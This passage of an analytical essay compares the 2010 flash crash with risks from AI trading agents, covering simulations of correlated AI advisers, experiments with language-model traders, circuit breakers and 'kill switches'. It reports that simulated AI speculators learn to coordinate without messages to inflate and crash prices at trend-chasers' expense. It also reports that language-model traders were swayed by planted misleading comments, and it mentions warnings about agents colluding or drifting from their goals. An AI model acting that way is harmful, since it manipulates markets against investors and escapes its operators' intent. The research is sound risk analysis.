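Markets also crashed suddenly when people did the trading. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, compare the flash crash with four earlier episodes in which large sales coincided with a fall in prices. They use the size of each sale and the market's volatility and usual volume to predict how far the sale should have moved prices.

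Their method measures time by trading activity instead of by the clock. They estimate that this "business time" runs about 225 times faster in the stock market as a whole than in a less liquid individual stock. Selling 5 percent of one day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5 percent of such a stock's daily volume every day for 225 days. Conventional estimates, which ignore this, predict far smaller falls than those that occurred.

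| Episode | Main sales | Actual fall | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | Shares bought with borrowed money | 25% | 46% |
| October 1987 | Portfolio insurance | 32% | 17% |
| Three days after the 1987 crash | Futures sold by George Soros, according to the press | 22% | 6% |
| January 2008 | A rogue trader's positions at the bank Société Générale | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| May 6, 2010 | The mutual fund's E-mini order | 5.1% | 0.6% |

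The Soros episode is the best evidence that flash crashes don't need algorithms. People still traded S&P 500 futures on an exchange floor when prices collapsed at the opening and recovered within minutes. A large order, too few buyers and hasty selling were enough to cause the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva mention other flash crashes in the early 1960s and in 1989, but leave them out of their analysis because no data exist on the size of the sales.

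The main crash of October 1987 is less helpful to critics of the analogy. To limit losses, investors using portfolio insurance sold index futures as the market fell, so one investor's sales could lower the price and cause others to sell under the same rule. Lenders created a similar loop in 1929 by forcing sales of shares that no longer covered the loans used to buy them. Feedback between mechanical rules is therefore older than electronic trading, and the danger seen in the flash crash may be general enough to affect AI agents too.

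The clearest difference automation made was in speed. In 1929, efforts to spread forced sales over several weeks may have helped keep the fall well below the prediction. In 2010 the fund sold everything in about 20 minutes, and the E-mini fell more than eight times as far as predicted from the size of the order, by far the largest such gap in the table. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the unusually rapid selling magnified the fall. But their formula leaves out the other sellers and the fragile state of the market, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to interaction between programs.

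### Narrow rules and flexible agents

In *The Telltale Trade*, a column in the trade press, Daly called the sell algorithm "unsophisticated". A capable AI agent with the same order could notice that the price was collapsing, search for news, wait or ask its owner what to do. A person, rather than the algorithm, also chose the selling method and decided not to set a price limit, although the firm had sold far more cautiously on an earlier occasion.

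On this view, the crash shows the danger of bad instructions and crude tools, and better tools would prevent another. This is a strong objection to using the sell algorithm as a model of an AI agent, because an agent that understood the order's purpose would probably not have mistaken a surge of reselling for a market with plenty of buyers.

The objection is weaker for the rest of the market. The stock-trading firms paused out of caution, but their pauses deepened the shortage of buyers. If Aldrich and his coauthors are right about the late price reports, programs that detected a fault in the feed also had good reason to withdraw. More perceptive agents might just have recognized the danger and left sooner.

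They might also have stayed to buy, because no news justified such a fall and an agent that could confirm this within seconds would have seen a bargain. Greater intelligence could therefore make a crash deeper or shallower, depending on whether the agents have money to spend and whether they expect others to buy. The events of 2010 cannot settle this question, but experiments with AI traders can begin to answer it.

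AI agents also have many more ways to affect one another. A trading program can place, change or cancel an order, so a short equation can describe much of what it does. Agents that write messages, negotiate and use software can influence one another in ways that price records don't capture. The figures from May 6, such as the HFTs' holdings or the speed of the fall, are therefore not useful for estimating how fast or how often groups of such agents would fail.

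### Recovery and frequency

Prices recovered quickly, and the 2014 version of *The Flash Crash* concludes that such events shake some traders' confidence but probably do little harm to the market's ability to direct money and spread risk. Some who use the analogy, including Bostrom and Chin, acknowledge its limits.

Similar conditions did not always produce a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin compared May 6 with August 9, 2011, when the E-mini market handled a record number of electronic messages. Investors were again nervous, and prices followed a similar path for much of the afternoon, but trading stayed orderly. The comparison shows that nervous investors and heavy automated trading are not enough on their own to cause a crash. However, one day cannot establish how rare flash crashes are, and regulators had already begun to change the trading rules by then.

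However, the market's quick recovery is weak reassurance about AI agents in other settings. Falling share prices attract buyers because the companies are still worth roughly what they were a few minutes earlier, and an exchange can stop trading or cancel a sale. If agents overload a power grid or publish confidential records, nothing comparable restores the system to its earlier state. The crash may therefore understate the harm when groups of agents fail, even if it exaggerates how easily they fail.

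## What studies of AI traders and later trading halts show

Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. Researchers therefore have no data on AI agents trading through a crisis, comparable to the E-mini data from May 6, and they rely on simulations. The evidence on trading halts is stronger because US stock markets have used new ones since 2010.

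### Whether AI agents react alike

Warnings about monoculture assume that agents built on the same few models will sell at the same time. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tests this for AI agents that manage household savings. The simulated market has 20 stocks, whose underlying returns come from 8,312 days of real US share prices between 1990 and 2022. Each day runs as follows:

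1. Every client's agent forms a view of each stock. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to the company that provides the agent's model, and part is specific to the client.
2. If the client talks to the agent, which happens more often after large market moves, the agent shifts money toward the stocks it prefers.
3. An automatic risk check runs for every agent. Half the agents hold fewer shares when the market becomes more volatile, and 30 percent halve their holdings when the client's losses exceed 15 percent.
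4. The agents' combined orders move prices, which feed into the next day's risk checks.

Kohli first calculates how many independent investors the agents amount to:

N = 1 ÷ [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in views that is specific to the client, ρ is the share of the rest that all models have in common, and H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and ρ at 0.48. One company had 80.5 percent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66 and N about 2, so millions of agents would hold views about as varied as those of two people. If every client had a different provider, N would still be only 3.5.

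But this uniformity did not make the whole market fall further. Kohli's main measure is the five-day fall in the stock index, caused by the agents' own trading, that is exceeded only 1 percent of the time. This fall grew with the agents' share of the market, from 0.62 percent when they managed 1 percent of it to 1.41 percent at 5 percent and 2.16 percent at 15 percent, but it barely changed with the number of providers. When agents share an opinion about a stock, they sell it and buy others, so they crowd into the same shares without leaving the market. They sell everything at once because of the risk checks.

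| Change to the agents | Effect on the measure of index falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | About 0% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A limit on the agents' combined trading on days of heavy trading | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk check | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The number of providers did matter when one of them was compromised. False bad news lowered the index by about 1.05 percent when it reached a provider with 80 percent of the agents, but by only 0.19 percent when it reached one of ten equal providers. When the false news reached every provider, the index fell by 1.2 to 1.3 percent however the agents were divided among them.

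Precautions caused most of the damage in Kohli's simulation, as the stock-trading firms' pauses did on May 6. However, Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulation also advances one day at a time, so it cannot produce a crash that lasts minutes. It has no traders who watch for forced selling and either buy at the low prices or sell before the forced sellers do.

Kohli took the value 0.48 from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, which measured how alike real language models trade. The researchers gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value. They then compared the remainder for each of the 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were, the more alike they traded. Whether they came from the same company made no significant difference.

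That is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid monoculture by buying models from several companies. But each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not 21 independent comparisons. Models stronger than the paper's most capable one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, have also been released since.

Other experiments found less uniform behavior. Sophia Kazinnik's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025) describes a game from *Ex Machina*, a study she co-wrote. Investors in a mutual fund can withdraw early for a small, certain payoff or wait for a larger, uncertain one. Programs that learned by Q-learning withdrew too often when the fund might default, which made the fund more fragile. Language models understood the game, but their beliefs varied, so their choices were less predictable and less coordinated.

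Language models may also be less inclined than people to follow a crowd. When researchers repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with them, the models relied mainly on their private information, although they herded in some versions where researchers told them to maximize profit. But agents that ignore one another will still sell together if they all interpret the same news in the same way.

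### Whether capable traders steady a market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* uses a simulation to test whether language models push a share's price toward its true value, which jumps from $100 to $120 and later drops to $90. The researchers replaced traders who bought and sold this single share at random with language models that saw a noisy estimate of its true value. The more traders they replaced, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

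A weaker model did better than the most capable one, however. In markets with no random traders, the average gap was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores much higher on general tests. The weaker model placed larger orders in response to a gap.

The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only language models were trading, the average gap grew to five to seven times its size in a market of random traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral and mixed.

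The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow bad advice. In all these simulations, a market maker keeps offering to buy and sell at prices 0.5 percent apart, whatever happens. Such offers vanished on May 6, so the experiment leaves out the shortage of buyers that was central to the crash.

More capable AI traders could also be dangerous for reasons that have little to do with mistakes. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research by the finance professors Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on AI speculators that exploit trend-chasers, investors who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen. In their simulations, the speculators learn by trial and error to plan ahead. They buy together to start a bubble, then sell together, which ends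 the bubble in something like a crash. They do this without instructions to cooperate and without sending one another messages.

An example with illustrative numbers, not Dou and Goldstein's, shows why this pays. Suppose that each 1,000 shares of net buying raises the price by $1, and that trend-chasers buy 800 shares for every $1 the price rose in the previous step, or sell 800 for every $1 it fell.

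| Step | Speculators | Trend-chasers | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | $100.00 |
| 1 | Buy 5,000 | – | $105.00 |
| 2 | Wait | Buy 4,000 | $109.00 |
| 3 | Sell 5,000 | Buy 3,200 | $107.20 |
| 4 | – | Sell 1,440 | $105.76 |
| Later steps | – | Sell the remaining 5,760 | Falls back to $100.00 |

If orders fill at the average of the prices before and after each step, the speculators buy at $102.50 and sell at $108.10. They make $28,000, and the trend-chasers lose the same amount. If half the speculators took part, the price would move half as far and their total profit would be $7,000, so each speculator earns twice as much when they all act together.

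In 2010, neither the mutual fund nor the HFTs set out to cause a crash. Dou and Goldstein's speculators, by contrast, can plan, so they cause the price to rise and fall and profit from both. Sarao's spoofing is a closer precedent because it also depended on provoking other traders. But the speculators' strategy needs plenty of trend-chasers, and in a real market, investors who know what a share is worth could shrink the bubble by selling.

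Bank of England officials have become more concerned over the past year. In October 2025, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reported that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told Parliament the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time. The committee identifies threats to the financial system. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. The committee's November assessment also considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

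In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if their goals drift from the ones they were given. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" for faulty AI models.

These are informed judgements about what could happen, and the officials are still looking for measurements. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on *Project Logos* (2026), which will put portfolio managers based on language models into a simulated market. Breeden hopes it will show which design features lead agents to herd.

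### Price bands and the morning of August 24, 2015

Regulators responded to the flash crash with halts for individual shares. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the first version began as a trial in June 2010, and on May 31, 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down. It prevents trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band is normally 5 percent either way, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

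The bands prevent the most absurd prices of May 6, because a $40 share can no longer trade at one cent a moment later. But on August 24, 2015, when worries about China's economy sent US shares sharply down at the opening, the new rule triggered 1,278 trading halts. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that ETFs accounted for more than 1,000 of the halts, or about 85 percent.

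An SEC report, described in InvestmentNews's *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, explains part of what went wrong. When the New York Stock Exchange opened, other safeguards against panic selling had kept nearly half the securities held by ETFs from starting to trade. Without those prices, traders could not easily tell what the funds were worth. The funds' own prices plunged and set off one halt after another. The missing prices cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks shares listed on the rival Nasdaq exchange also swung wildly.

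Another cause was how the rule set the middle of the band. If a security had no trade in the opening auction, the rule used the midpoint between the first offers to buy and sell. Suppose a fund is worth $98, but the only offers are to buy at $70 and to sell at $100. The midpoint is $85, and a band of 10 percent around it ends at $93.50. Buyers then cannot pay $98, and the rule keeps halting trading as the price recovers. The exchanges' analysis, cited by the SEC, found that most halts occurred in securities with no opening-auction trade. The exchanges changed the method in July 2016.

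ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, argued that the bands had worked and blamed flaws in other trading rules. It had an interest in defending ETFs, but The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the SEC's study also found fault with opening procedures and trading rules. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that the exchanges made matters worse by handling the halts inconsistently. The New York exchange's slow mode had caused a similar problem in 2010.

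A halt can also do harm before it begins. Investors who expect one may rush to sell while they still can, much as depositors rush to withdraw money in a bank run, and their selling makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The finance professor Hui Chen and several coauthors have shown in a theoretical model how a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it. If selling now costs an investor 1 percent and being trapped by a halt would cost 5 percent, waiting makes sense only while the chance of a halt is below 20 percent. AI agents that estimate this chance in the same way could all sell at once.

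China's stock market may have experienced the magnet effect in January 2016. A 5 percent fall triggered a 15-minute halt. Within minutes of reopening, the market reached the 7 percent limit that closed it for the day. This happened twice in the rule's first week, and regulators then suspended it. The five-second pause in the E-mini avoided the problem partly because it didn't keep anyone from trading for long.

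### What a pause needs

Proposals to pause AI agents outside finance borrow from futures exchanges, which have unusual advantages. A futures exchange has one place where trading can be stopped, one price that shows when something is wrong, a record of who placed each order, and the power to cancel trades afterwards. Even the stock market has these only in part, because shares trade in many places, and on August 24 its rule for halting trading used misleading prices.

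Kohli's simulation suggests that a regulator could track how much all the agents are selling, even though no single firm can see this and firms cannot share their clients' trades. The regulator needs only the total, so each firm could submit an encrypted sum, with a little random noise added to protect clients, and the regulator would see only the combined figure. With 10 million clients, a limit on trading based on this noisy total reduced the measure of index falls by 41 percent, as much as a limit based on exact data. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on an additional 23 percent of days. The method also requires cooperation from the firms and someone with the authority to impose the limit.

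A warning signal is harder to find outside financial markets. A price summarizes what every buyer and seller is doing, but no single number does this for a group of agents that write software or negotiate contracts. Their operators could count messages, errors or money spent, but a sudden rise in any of these may only mean the agents are busy.

Payment systems may be the nearest equivalent to an exchange for agents that shop. Their operators can see which account is paying, hold back a payment and sometimes return the money. Breeden said that consumers have so far mainly used agents for recommendations and still make the purchase themselves, so there is time to build such controls before agents take over that step. But she also listed basic open questions, including how people authorize an agent to make many purchases and who is liable when it makes a mistake. A payment system could not stop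 harmful actions that involve no payment, such as an agent publishing a false report that other agents then act on.

Stopping must also be safe. During the E-mini's pause, traders kept the contracts they already held. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, or while balancing supply and demand on a power grid, may leave things worse than if it had continued. Its designers would have to decide in advance what state it should return to, and agents that depend on one another would need to return to theirs in the right order.
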